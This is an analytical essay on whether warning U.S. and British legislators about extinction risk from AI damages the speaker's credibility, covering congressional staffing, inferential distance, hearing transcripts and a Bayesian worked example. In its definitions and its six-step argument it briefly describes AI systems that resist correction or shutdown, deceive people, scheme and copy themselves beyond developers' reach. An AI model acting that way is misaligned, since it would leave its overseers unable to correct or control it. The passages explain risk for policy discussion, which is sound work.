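# Does warning policymakers about existential risk from AI cost the speaker credibility?

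## The question, the audience and what would count as an answer

People who brief legislators about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether to tell them that it could cause human extinction. Some expect legislators to dismiss the speaker as a crank and reject any practical proposals that come with the warning. Others think legislators believe plain speech, and that softening the message is what hurts the speaker's credibility. Part of the disagreement is about values, since some people would say what they believe regardless of the consequences. But much of it is about the factual question of whether the warning lowers the listener's opinion of the speaker.

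One setting for a warning about existential risk from AI is a half-hour meeting in Washington between a visitor and a staffer, an employee of a legislator or committee who meets outside groups, filters information and drafts positions. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, a manual for volunteers from a group that wants to pause AI development, has a sample agenda with five minutes for introductions, ten for the problem and its solution, five for a request and ten for questions about the office's own views. The ten minutes on the problem and its solution matter most, and in that time the visitor has to explain how fast AI has advanced, why it is dangerous, why they personally care and which bill would help.

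The guide's sample script includes the strong wording that many experts worry future AIs could pose "an existential risk to humanity", then moves to pathogens and nuclear launch systems, which are easier to picture. The guide also recommends tying the message to whatever the legislator already works on, for example by discussing lost jobs with an office that cares about labour. A visitor who follows all of this advice still has to decide what to spend most of the ten minutes on. When the visitor makes the request, the staffer will probably reply that they can't speak for the member but will get back to the visitor. Nobody could tell from that answer whether the word "extinction" helped, hurt or made no difference.

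### Who hears the warning

The visitor is unlikely to meet the legislator, as PauseAI tells its volunteers. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted about 15 staff in the average House member's office, with about eight in Washington and the rest in the member's district. The law caps each office at 18 permanent employees, plus up to four part-time or temporary ones. Senators have about 30 staff on average, according to *Capitol Hill staff 101*, a guide from the American Academy of Family Physicians. Only some of these people work on policy. The others answer phones, manage the schedule, deal with the press or help constituents in disputes with federal agencies.

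The Congressional Research Service (2025), which does research for Congress, analysed 1,377 job advertisements that members' offices placed over roughly a decade. Three of these posts matter most here. A legislative assistant covers one to nine issues, drafts bills and talking points, writes to constituents and meets advocacy groups. Offices typically ask for no more than two years' experience in Congress. In the House, a legislative director supervises the legislative staff, briefs the member on all policy matters and often covers up to seven issues as well. The Senate equivalent manages 12 to 18 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff*. The chief of staff is the member's most senior aide and advises on strategy and priorities. The Research Service cautions that it can't tell how representative the advertisements are, but they suggest that these staff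 have little time for any one subject.

Committee staff work only on policy in the committee's area and tend to be experts in it, whereas personal staff are generalists who tend to have the member's trust. Petersen counted 1,170 staff on House committees in 2023 and 6,680 in members' own offices. Constituents are most likely to meet personal staff, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Guide to Congressional Staff and Roles*. So the person who hears the warning usually handles AI as one of several issues.

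That person's office is probably less able to check a technical argument than it once was. Crosson, Furnas and colleagues (2021), in *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices*, used 236,000 payroll records to show that House members have shifted resources since the 1990s from legislative work to representing constituents. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, 81% of senior congressional staffers called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. A staffer in this position can't work through the case for an unfamiliar danger from the beginning. It is quicker to judge the person presenting it, which is why briefers worry so much about how they come across.

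British offices are smaller still. A member of Parliament (MP) usually has three to five staff, many of them busy mainly with constituents' problems, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. García Martínez is a policy adviser at ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs legislators on AI risk. The core staffing budget similarly allows for a "notional" office of five full-time staff, according to the written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority* (2026). Peers, who sit in the House of Lords, often have less support than MPs, and some have no staff. They can claim a daily allowance and certain travel costs, but Parliament offers no money specifically for secretaries or researchers (official reply in Parallel Parliament's *Peers*, 2021).

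This changes whom the speaker meets. García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 and held only eight further meetings with staff alone. An American volunteer with the same message would mostly meet staff. Unlike a legislator, who can decide on the spot to support something, a staffer has to take the idea to a superior and, in doing so, vouch for it.

### What the words mean

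An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. If AI systems came to run the world's armies and factories and people never regained a say, that would count even if nobody had died. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not end humanity. An example is an attacker using AI to design a pathogen that kills ten million people. Speakers often move from one kind of risk to the other, as PauseAI's script does. This makes reactions hard to interpret, because a staffer who agrees about the pathogen has not necessarily agreed about extinction.

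Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at almost all mental tasks, such as a single system that beat the best virologists at virology and the best generals at strategy. The word now has a second meaning in Washington. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call the whole technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order left existing legal definitions alone for the time being, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name*. Not all agencies have followed it, and the term still usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A speaker who warns policymakers about superintelligence may therefore need to add that they don't mean ordinary chatbots.

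Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a company might switch off an AI agent and then find copies of it running on someone else's servers, where the company can't shut them down. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* explains that the scenarios in the main international scientific report on AI safety involve systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Published definitions differ in how much harm has to follow. The harm could range from little damage, if the loss of control is brief and local, to an existential catastrophe if it is permanent and general. People in AI policy often regard the whole category as speculative and close to science fiction, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, and cautious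 briefers fear this reaction.

Credibility is a listener's judgement that a speaker is competent and honest. A staffer shows this judgement by phoning a visitor months after they met, when an AI bill reaches committee, to ask what a clause would do. A listener may also see one of these qualities in a speaker but not the other. García Martínez reports that some parliamentarians suspect technology executives of hyping AI to attract investment. These parliamentarians doubt the executives' motives even though they don't doubt that the executives understand AI.

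An audience effect occurs when different listeners receive the same message differently. A committee specialist who has sat through hearings on AI might find an extinction warning familiar, while a legislative assistant who also covers farming and veterans' benefits might find it bizarre. The assistant has to follow more unfamiliar steps of reasoning to reach the same conclusion, a gap that advocates call inferential distance.

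### Belief in the speaker, belief in the claim, and action

Arguments about whether the warning "works" often conflate three outcomes: whether the listener finds the speaker credible, believes the claim, or does anything about it. Each can occur without the others. A staffer may find a visitor competent and sincere but still consider extinction far-fetched. Another may distrust the visitor but already believe the claim after hearing it from scientists. A legislator may back a bill because constituents want it, without having a view about extinction or remembering who briefed the office. Many people who trust the speaker and believe the claim will do nothing, because the issue falls outside their committee or there is no bill to support.

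The question is about the speaker's credibility, though most briefers care about it because they want action. Evidence often concerns an outcome other than credibility. Before ControlAI began, people told García Martínez's team that such a strongly worded statement would never gain lawmakers' support. That prediction was about action. It could have come true because the wording made the team look foolish, or because lawmakers who respected the team saw no advantage in signing. Even if it proved false, the team might have lost credibility with the lawmakers who declined.

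Outsiders can't observe belief directly, so they rely on signals that vary widely in strength. A polite hearing is the weakest. García Martínez observes that parliamentarians and their staff will not tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of their time. A friendly half hour is therefore compatible with almost any opinion of the speaker. Private agreement is somewhat stronger evidence. A staffer who says "this worries me too" has committed to something, but risks little because nobody outside the room will hear it.

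A public statement requires more of a legislator, who may have to defend it to constituents and colleagues. García Martínez expects legislators to avoid speaking on any argument they can't repeat in their own words. Legislative work requires still more, because an office has to take time from other issues to draft an amendment, press a witness at a hearing or lead on a bill. Adding a name to a colleague's bill requires much less and is closer to making a public statement.

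This ladder ranks commitment, which is an imperfect guide to credibility. An offer to introduce the visitor to a colleague ranks fairly low, between private agreement and a public statement, yet it is good evidence of what the staffer thinks of the visitor, because the staffer risks their own reputation by making the introduction. García Martínez lists such offers among the "tangible signals" worth watching. A vote for an AI bill ranks much higher but may have nothing to do with any briefing. The absence of a strong signal is little evidence either way, since most meetings on most subjects lead to no legislation.

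### The comparison that a credibility cost requires

A credibility cost is the fall in a speaker's credibility caused by giving a particular message, compared with giving another. To measure it, a researcher would hold the speaker and the kind of listener fixed and change only the message:

credibility cost = average credibility after the alternative message − average credibility after the extinction warning

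Suppose staffers rate a speaker's credibility from 1 to 7, and the average is 5.5 after a warning about an AI-assisted pandemic and 5.1 after a warning about extinction. The credibility loss from the extinction warning is the difference, 0.4 points. Compared with a talk about jobs, the loss might be larger or zero, so a claim that the warning reduces credibility is incomplete unless it names the alternative. A negative loss would mean that the warning raised the speaker's credibility relative to the alternative. A drop in credibility over the course of a meeting doesn't establish a loss in this sense, because the softer message might have lowered it just as much.

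A test of whether warning about extinction reduces credibility has to keep the speaker the same, because a claim that sounds wild from a volunteer may sound responsible from a Nobel laureate. García Martínez contrasts two openings. One simply asserts that AI poses an extinction risk, which invites the reply "How so?" and leaves the adviser to prove it. The other quotes the 2023 statement in which leading scientists and AI executives called for attention to that risk, and presents the list of signatories. García Martínez prefers the second, explaining that a policy adviser at a civil society group lacks the authority to make the case alone. The advice may well be right, but both openings mention extinction and they differ in who stands behind the claim. Comparing them would therefore show the effect of borrowed authority, not whether mentioning extinction reduces the speaker's credibility.

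Real meetings almost never allow the comparison between the two messages, partly because staffers are polite. If a staffer gives the same pleasant, non-committal answer after either message, a real loss of credibility won't show until staff stop returning calls. Even then, visitors can't tell whether the staff think less of them or have too many messages to answer.

Self-selection, the bias that arises when the people observed chose to take part, also distorts the record. Legislators who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. García Martínez began by seeking out parliamentarians with an interest in AI and later found that cold approaches also worked, which widens the sample but still leaves out everyone who declined. Visitors may also choose their message to suit the office. If a group spoke of extinction to ten sympathetic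 offices and of cyberattacks to ten sceptical ones, and heard back from six of the first ten and two of the second, the extinction message would look three times as effective even if the wording had no effect.

Concern about AI has also been rising, which makes it hard to compare meetings from different years. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and urged leaders not to hand society over to AI. President Trump, explaining his preference for "super intelligence", added that it might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. A group that spoke cautiously a few years ago and bluntly in 2026 could find its meetings going better for reasons unrelated to its wording. Its bluntness might even be hurting its credibility without the group noticing, because rising concern hides the effect.

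Tossing a coin before each meeting to choose the message would deal with the last two problems, because chance would decide which offices heard which message, and when. Staffers may still be polite to a visitor's face whatever they think, so the trial would also need a measure that politeness doesn't affect, such as a confidential rating or a record of who calls back. Few advocates have much reason to run such a trial, because they would have to use the message they consider worse in half of their meetings.

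## Inferential distance and how concerns are misheard

When a briefing goes badly, advocates often blame inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's conclusion. *Inferential Distance*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies the term to two people and one piece of knowledge, so the distance to the same claim can differ between listeners.

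The idea of inferential distance comes from *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. He begins with the bands of at most 200 hunter-gatherers in which humans evolved. They had no writing, and everyone in a band knew roughly the same things, so one step of explanation was nearly always enough. Someone who discovered an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but didn't have to explain what an oasis was or why they should drink. Someone who made a claim with no obvious support was probably lying or stupid, and if they got indignant when others doubted them, they seemed mad. Yudkowsky suggests that people still expect explanations to be this short, both when they speak and when they listen.

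Yudkowsky's main example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist, who has learned from the history of science to value simple theories, will find this a strong argument. Many other people will find it mildly interesting and wonder why the biologist treats it as decisive. The biologist then decides that there is no point in talking to non-scientists. Something similar might happen in a briefing on AI if a visitor says that nobody knows how to align these systems and expects the staffer to be alarmed. A staffer who doesn't know what "align" means here sees only a person attaching great weight to an obscure remark.

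The visitor can't fix this by pointing out that the staffer lacks the background. Yudkowsky warns that any hint of special knowledge comes across as condescending. Skipping the steps risks sounding mad, so the visitor has to begin with something the staffer already accepts and build from there, which may take longer than a half-hour meeting allows. Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation is speculative, and he offers no evidence for it. But the advice doesn't depend on it, because people could underestimate inferential distances for a more ordinary reason, such as forgetting what it was like not to know something.

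Speakers also overestimate how well listeners understand them. In *Illusion of Transparency*, Yudkowsky describes a 2002 experiment by Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly. They gave speakers ambiguous sentences to say to listeners, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", and showed the speakers a picture of the intended meaning. Speakers thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but listeners had understood only 61% of the time. In 46% of the cases where a listener misunderstood, the speaker thought the listener had understood. People who overheard the exchange expected listeners to understand only 56% of the time, so the speakers' overconfidence seems to come from knowing what they meant.

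These percentages won't carry over to briefings, where the argument is longer and listeners can ask questions. But the problem could easily be worse there, because staffers are polite. According to a friend's account of one advocate's meetings in Washington, a staffer kept nodding, asked nothing and said 20 minutes later that the office would consider the points, so the advocate couldn't tell how much the staffer had understood.

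### The chain behind an extinction warning

"AI could cause human extinction" is a short sentence that rests on a long argument. One way of dividing the argument gives six steps:

1. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line. An algorithm adjusts a very large network of numbers until it captures patterns in data, so engineers don't program the system's abilities directly.
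2. Nobody can simply read a system's goals from those numbers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in a podcast that people understood maybe 3% of how AI systems work, a remark that García Martínez quotes.
3. Companies are turning these systems into agents, which carry out tasks with little human instruction.
4. AI may come to outperform humans at almost all mental tasks.
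5. A system with goals its developers didn't intend may resist correction, because a corrected system would no longer pursue them.
6. If people lose control of such a system, they may never regain it, and the harm may be irreversible. Extinction is the worst case.

Suppose that each step persuades 80% of the people who hear it, and that accepting one step has no bearing on accepting the next. The share of listeners who accept all six is then:

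0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

Each step looks persuasive on its own, but about three quarters of listeners drop out before the end. A committee specialist who already accepts the first three steps has only three left, so their chance of reaching the end would be 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, about twice that of other listeners. These figures describe how many listeners accept the argument, not how likely extinction is.

The model underestimates how many listeners accept the whole argument if accepting one step makes the next easier to accept. A staffer who has just learned that developers train AI systems rather than write them already has most of what they need to understand why nobody can read off the systems' goals. If 80% accept the first step, and 95% of the remaining listeners accept each later one, about 62% accept them all. In the extreme case, the same 80% accept every step and the other 20% reject every step, perhaps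 because of their general attitude to technology, so the length of the chain makes no difference.

Listeners can also accept the conclusion without following the argument, because they trust the people who endorse it. If half of the 74% who drop out accepted it this way, the share who accept the conclusion would rise from 26% to 63%. García Martínez relies on this trust when he shows parliamentarians the list of eminent signatories. Jacob Coxon, a much less eminent speaker, had a similar effect in September 2026, when he quit Anthropic after four months and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on the social network X, and many members of Congress called for new regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Few of those viewers can have worked through six steps first. Coxon had an insider's authority, but Axios reports that other insiders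 had given similar warnings for years, so timing and tone probably mattered too.

A much shorter version of the argument is that building something far cleverer than ourselves seems dangerous. Many people find this intuitive, but listeners tend to raise objections about the steps it skips. They may ask why this would happen within their lifetime, how software could hurt anyone in the physical world, or why engineers wouldn't just solve the problem. To answer, the speaker has to return to the long argument, though at least the listener has now asked for it.

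### Heard, rounded off or dismissed

When the inferential distance is long, a listener may still understand the concern as the speaker meant it, and then accept or reject it. They may instead dismiss it without much thought, or round it off to the nearest familiar concern, such as by taking "loss of control" to mean deepfakes or competition with China.

Cautious briefers fear dismissal, which can damage the speaker's credibility. Rounding off is harder to notice because it may not hurt the speaker's credibility. Staffers might even think better of a visitor who seems to share a worry they already have. But their belief in the visitor's actual claim hasn't changed, and any action that follows may address a different problem.

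Describing AI as an arms race or a weapon may also make the misunderstanding worse. The Washington advocate whose listener nodded for 20 minutes avoids these terms. Some staffers had already heard them from others, and in the advocate's experience this sometimes made the staffers less concerned about catastrophe and more interested in expanding AI capabilities to "outcompete China". The account is second-hand and gives no numbers, but the mechanism is plausible. Congress has often dealt with dangerous technologies that a rival might get first, and it usually responds by trying to get them sooner. A staffer who sees AI this way will accept that it is powerful and dangerous, and therefore conclude that the country should speed up.

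A better documented case comes from a U.S. Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, transcribed in *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, read out an earlier statement by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest nightmare in the long term, and asked whether Altman shared it.

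Altman answered the question about jobs, predicting that AI would automate some and create better ones. Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive, spoke about retraining workers. Only the third witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, objected. He told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told them what was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction in either answer.

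This case suggests that plain words don't always prevent misunderstanding. Blumenthal had the phrase "the continued existence of humanity" in writing, which is about as plain as the warning could be, and still took it to be about employment, or at least offered that reading. But Altman didn't give the warning at the hearing itself, and he passed up an easy opportunity to correct the senator. Clear wording may work better when the speaker is willing to repeat it. The transcript doesn't show whether Blumenthal misunderstood or was steering the witness towards a subject the subcommittee could act on.

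In the White House's 2016 report on the future of AI, a committee of the National Science and Technology Council considered a future in which superintelligent machines left humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It decided the best way to prepare for such risks was to deal with present ones, such as security, privacy and safety, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities. Long-term concerns, it said, "should have little impact on current policy". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, quotes the report at length in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

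But the committee had understood the concern, described it accurately, and given two reasons for setting it aside. It said that industry experts agreed human-level AI was at least decades away, and that the right policies for the near and medium term would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. Someone could reject both reasons, and the first is less convincing now, but explaining again why AI might resist correction would not have answered either. The committee's recommendations addressed familiar risks instead of the unfamiliar one, even though it understood the difference.

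Since September 2026, official vocabulary has made one kind of mishearing more likely. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, and Giella reports that the White House has launched a competition for children to explore it. A federal official who hears that superintelligence could end humanity may now think first of the AI that schoolchildren are being encouraged to try.

Outright dismissal appears in the public comments that the White House collected before its 2016 report, from which MIRI published a selection. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". But he also made an argument that a speaker could answer, which was that nobody had quantified the risk, so officials shouldn't speak of it as though it were known.

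### What listeners did not know

Reports from meetings suggest where explanations need to start. About 80–85% of the parliamentarians in García Martínez's first round of briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, which for most meant occasionally using a chatbot for a basic task, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, but it described most decision-makers as "still in the dark" about extinction risk (ControlAI, 2026). The group was announcing plans to expand at the time, so it had a reason to stress how much work remained.

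The American examples come from Jason Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. García Martínez quotes them with approval in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. In February 2025, a member of the House didn't know that people can't naturally interpret what goes on inside large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked for materials to help explain what a data center is.

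Only the second example is a missing step in the argument for extinction risk. A staffer needs to know whistleblower law to judge a particular bill, but not to follow that argument. Not knowing what a data center is matters mainly because explaining it takes up meeting time. Green-Lowe chose all three anecdotes to argue for more advocacy, and they don't show how common such gaps are. They do suggest that a visitor can't assume much background knowledge, even in an office that deals with AI legislation.

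British parliamentarians had similar gaps at the first and fifth steps. According to García Martínez, they were very surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive people or resist being shut down without any engineer having programmed them to. Someone who thinks of software as a list of instructions will naturally assume that a programmer put the bad behaviour in and could take it out.

Others assume that a system has to be conscious or evil to scheme, that is, to secretly pursue goals its developers didn't intend. García Martínez replies that the system need only work out that the developer's intended strategy isn't the best one for its own long-term goals. The misconception is at least a decade old. In 2016, in one of the comments that MIRI published, Tim Day of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the White House that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient.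 Because he attributed this idea to the people who were worried, Day could reject their whole concern as a misunderstanding of what AI is.

A third belief is that somebody responsible will step in. After hearing about the risks, one parliamentarian told García Martínez's team that if a company were building an unacceptably dangerous system, "the board will stop it". The six-step chain leaves this belief out because it assumes that nobody will prevent the harm in time. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly, and finds that most people quickly see they don't. That is a good way to reopen the conversation, but boards that sometimes fail might still stop the most dangerous projects. A speaker who wants to show otherwise needs evidence about AI companies in particular.

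### The gap in experience

A staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" García Martínez found the staffer's view relatively common in 2024 and 2025. The fourth step, that AI may come to outperform humans at almost everything, must sound absurd to someone with that experience. García Martínez jokes that one robot doing a backflip conveys what is coming better than any polished pitch.

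Much more capable models have not closed this gap. In September 2026, Axios contrasted a mid-career manager with a data scientist at Anthropic. The manager has little time to experiment, uses AI mostly to search and write emails, and doesn't understand the hype. The data scientist watches AI improve all day, then spends nights and weekends with people who discuss whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Employees of the big AI companies also work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months in advance.

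This differs from the distance that Yudkowsky describes. His biologist and physicist can look at the same fossils, and the difficulty lies in the reasoning. A staffer can't look at an unreleased model, so however patiently an insider explains the steps, the staffer has to take some of the evidence on trust, and many people distrust AI companies. Axios points out that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. More explanation from the same company is unlikely to change that, but a demonstration or a speaker with no commercial interest in AI might.

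### Distance or disagreement

Some people understand the argument and think it is wrong, but the idea of inferential distance conveniently lets advocates treat any rejection as a failure of explanation. To tell disagreement from misunderstanding, a speaker can supply the missing step and see whether the listener's view changes, or ask the listener to put the argument in their own words. A listener who can state it accurately and still rejects it understands the argument and disagrees with it.

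By this test, the beliefs about consciousness and programmed misbehaviour come mostly from inferential distance. Each rests on a factual mistake that a speaker can correct in a few sentences, although the listener may then find another reason for doubt. The chicken-recipes remark comes partly from distance and partly from a lack of experience, which a live demonstration would probably change faster than an argument. The belief in company boards is hard to classify, because it might be an assumption the parliamentarian had never examined or a considered view of how companies behave.

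The clearest informed disagreement comes from the people who knew most about AI in 2016. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Sven Koenig, writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, said that most experts thought it was decades away and might never arrive. MIRI included both comments in its selection. Smith did worry about loss of control, and wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. But he considered the problem "no different" for AI than for other autonomous systems, and gave high-speed financial trading as an example of the danger. People who worry about extinction might say that Smith reduced their concern to an ordinary engineering problem, and Smith might have replied that it was one. An outsider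 can't tell from the text alone which side had missed something.

Other disagreements are about priorities. One staffer told the advocate in Washington that the United States needed to innovate in AI as much as possible, and that safety measures shouldn't get in the way. This person may have understood every step of the argument and judged the risk worth taking. A British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian wanted a practical next step, and there is no sign that they doubted the claim or the speaker. García Martínez now mentions such a step earlier in the conversation.

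If an extinction warning hurts the speaker's credibility because of inferential distance, the speaker should lose less credibility when they explain the steps of the argument first, and when listeners already know those steps. If listeners understand the argument and disagree with it, explaining the steps will do little, and specialists may judge the speaker more harshly than generalists do. An experimenter could test this by giving some listeners the warning alone and others the warning with its reasoning, and comparing each with a milder message of the same length. Length matters because a visitor who spends eight minutes of a ten-minute meeting explaining how AI works has only two left to discuss the bill.

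## The arguments for and against naming extinction

Some briefers leave extinction out because they expect the word to discredit them before they have given their reasons. Others think briefers lose credibility when listeners notice the omission. Both sides are predicting how busy listeners who don't know the speaker will judge them, and they often draw opposite lessons from the same events.

### An extreme claim as evidence about the speaker

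Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and used to be OpenAI's policy director, so he knows many of the people who warn policymakers about existential risk from AI. In *Import AI 410* (Clark, 2025), he calls their motives "eschatological", because they believe AI could literally end the world, and he thinks they often don't recognise "how completely crazy they sound".

Clark asks his readers to imagine a senior policymaker's morning. There is a land war in Europe, changes in world trade may raise prices, the United States and China seem bound to collide, and a classified briefing describes seventeen groups planning attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD says that people like themselves are building something like a god, that it will arrive in two years, and that everyone will die unless the policymaker makes it a priority now.

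The policymaker can't check the claim about AI, but has probably met people with wild predictions before, and most of those people were wrong. So the policymaker treats the claim as evidence about the visitor's credibility. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior House Democrat, speaking in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon's public warning, as saying that anyone who brings "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility". This states the cautious case plainly, but it is one person's summary of their own reactions, and it doesn't show how they would have rated the same visitors after a milder message.

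The same lawmaker thought Coxon was wrong and thought less of people who talk like him, but still supported the modest step of creating a select committee on AI. One reason was that the committee would save their own staff from having to learn the subject.

Other legislators consider what the speaker has to gain. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) collected Republican senators' reactions to the insiders' warnings. To Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, the warnings looked like rent-seeking, with big companies wanting rules that would lock out competitors. Rick Scott said companies used to ask him for regulation when he was governor of Florida, and he took this to mean they didn't want competition. Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell. A volunteer from a campaign group gives these senators less reason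 for suspicion, though they may still think the companies have misled the volunteer.

A good record can work in the speaker's favour. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he tends to ignore dramatic predictions about AI, especially from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy. But he took one from Clark more seriously than he would have from many other sources, because Clark has written an excellent newsletter for years. Willison isn't a policymaker, but a staffer who has relied on someone's advice before might reason the same way.

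### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how a warning can change a listener's view of both the speaker and the claim. Suppose that before a meeting, a staffer thinks there is an 80% chance that a visitor is reliable, meaning competent and honest, and a 2% chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. The staffer treats these as separate questions.

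The staffer also has expectations about who gives such warnings. A reliable visitor would give one with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.02 if it were false. An unreliable visitor would give one with probability 0.3 either way, perhaps because they are chasing attention or have fallen for a fad. The visitor then gives the warning. There are four possible situations:

| Visitor | Claim | Probability before the meeting | Probability of a warning | Product |
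|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | True | 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 | 0.9 | 0.0144 |
| Reliable | False | 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784 | 0.02 | 0.0157 |
| Unreliable | True | 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 | 0.3 | 0.0012 |
| Unreliable | False | 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196 | 0.3 | 0.0588 |

The products add up to 0.0901, which is how likely the staffer thought a warning was in the first place. Dividing by that total gives the staffer's new opinions:

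reliability after the warning = (0.0144 + 0.0157) / 0.0901 ≈ 0.33

belief in the claim after the warning = (0.0144 + 0.0012) / 0.0901 ≈ 0.17

The visitor's credibility has fallen from 0.8 to 0.33, but the staffer now thinks the claim is more than eight times as likely as before. Both changes are reasonable, because the most likely explanation for such a surprising claim is that the visitor is unreliable, but there is some chance that the visitor is reliable and right. An advocate might accept this result if they care only about spreading the idea, but probably not if they need the office to take their next call.

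If the staffer instead starts with a probability of 0.20 for the claim and everything else stays the same, the warning raises that probability to about 0.72. The staffer's probability that the visitor is reliable also ends near 0.72, which is only slightly lower than before. If the staffer starts above about 0.32 for the claim, the visitor's credibility rises, because the staffer then expects reliable visitors to give the warning more often than unreliable ones.

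Measuring the loss of credibility requires comparing the warning with something else the visitor could have said. If the visitor had instead talked about cyberattacks, and reliable and unreliable visitors were equally likely to do so, each staffer's estimate of the visitor's reliability would have stayed at 0.8. Compared with that message, the extinction warning lowers the estimate by about 0.47 for the first staffer and 0.08 for the second. The speaker and the words are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what each staffer believed beforehand.

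It also explains why endorsements by experts could matter so much. A staffer who already knows that eminent scientists have given the same warning may start at 0.20 instead of 0.02. But moving a listener that far takes evidence about twelve times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A staffer who thinks the signatories are promoting their own companies will move much less.

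The visitor's apparent motives matter too. Suppose the staffer in the first case thinks an unreliable visitor of this kind would give the warning with probability 0.05 instead of 0.3, perhaps because the visitor is a retired scientist with nothing to sell. The staffer's estimate of the visitor's reliability then falls only to 0.75, and their belief in the claim rises to 0.36. By contrast, the senators who suspect rent-seeking think a self-interested company would be very likely to give this warning, so they learn little about AI from hearing it.

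The numbers in this example are invented, and no staffer does this arithmetic in a meeting. The example also ends when the visitor gives the warning, whereas a real visitor can use the rest of the half hour to show that they know the subject. Still, it shows that a warning can make a listener find the speaker less credible and also persuade that same listener.

### Attention, action and reward

A policymaker may believe the visitor and still have reasons to do nothing. Clark points out that learning about AI takes staff time that could go to helping constituents with medical problems or jobs. The policymaker would then consult experts and find that some call the technology hype, some call it very important but don't want the government to regulate it, and some expect it to kill everyone. Each camp thinks the others are badly mistaken.

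Every policy also makes somebody angry. Export controls on chips cost a large industry money and worsen relations with other countries. A new government institute takes people or funds from other priorities. Voluntary commitments leave a few busy officials dealing with companies that have more staff and better information, and critics will still say the companies captured the officials. A new law requires a large coalition, and opponents will spend years looking for its failures.

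If all this succeeds, the policymaker has prevented or delayed a disaster that most people had never heard of, and nobody can easily tell whether the policy helped. In Clark's story, the policymaker goes back to the worried visitor and learns that these steps were the minimum needed to buy time for the really hard problems.

Clark's argument about attention and reward concerns action more than credibility, but the two might be connected. A visitor who demands that an office stop a global industry, without knowing what the office can do, may seem not to understand government. The staffer would then think the visitor less competent, even if the staffer didn't dispute what the visitor said about AI.

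Clark's main complaint is that advocates fail to imagine how the meeting looks to the policymaker. He doesn't conclude that they should keep quiet, and he says he isn't criticising people who believe superintelligence is possible. By early March 2025 he had announced that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" about their views on AI that year, as Willison noted.

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, adds a political explanation. He thinks the safety movement owed its early successes to good timing. In 2023 politicians knew that they didn't understand AI and wanted someone to explain it, so experts could add warnings about risk to the scarce information they provided. By 2025, in his view, politicians knew more about AI, though less than they thought, and saw an expert who came to explain it as just another lobbyist.

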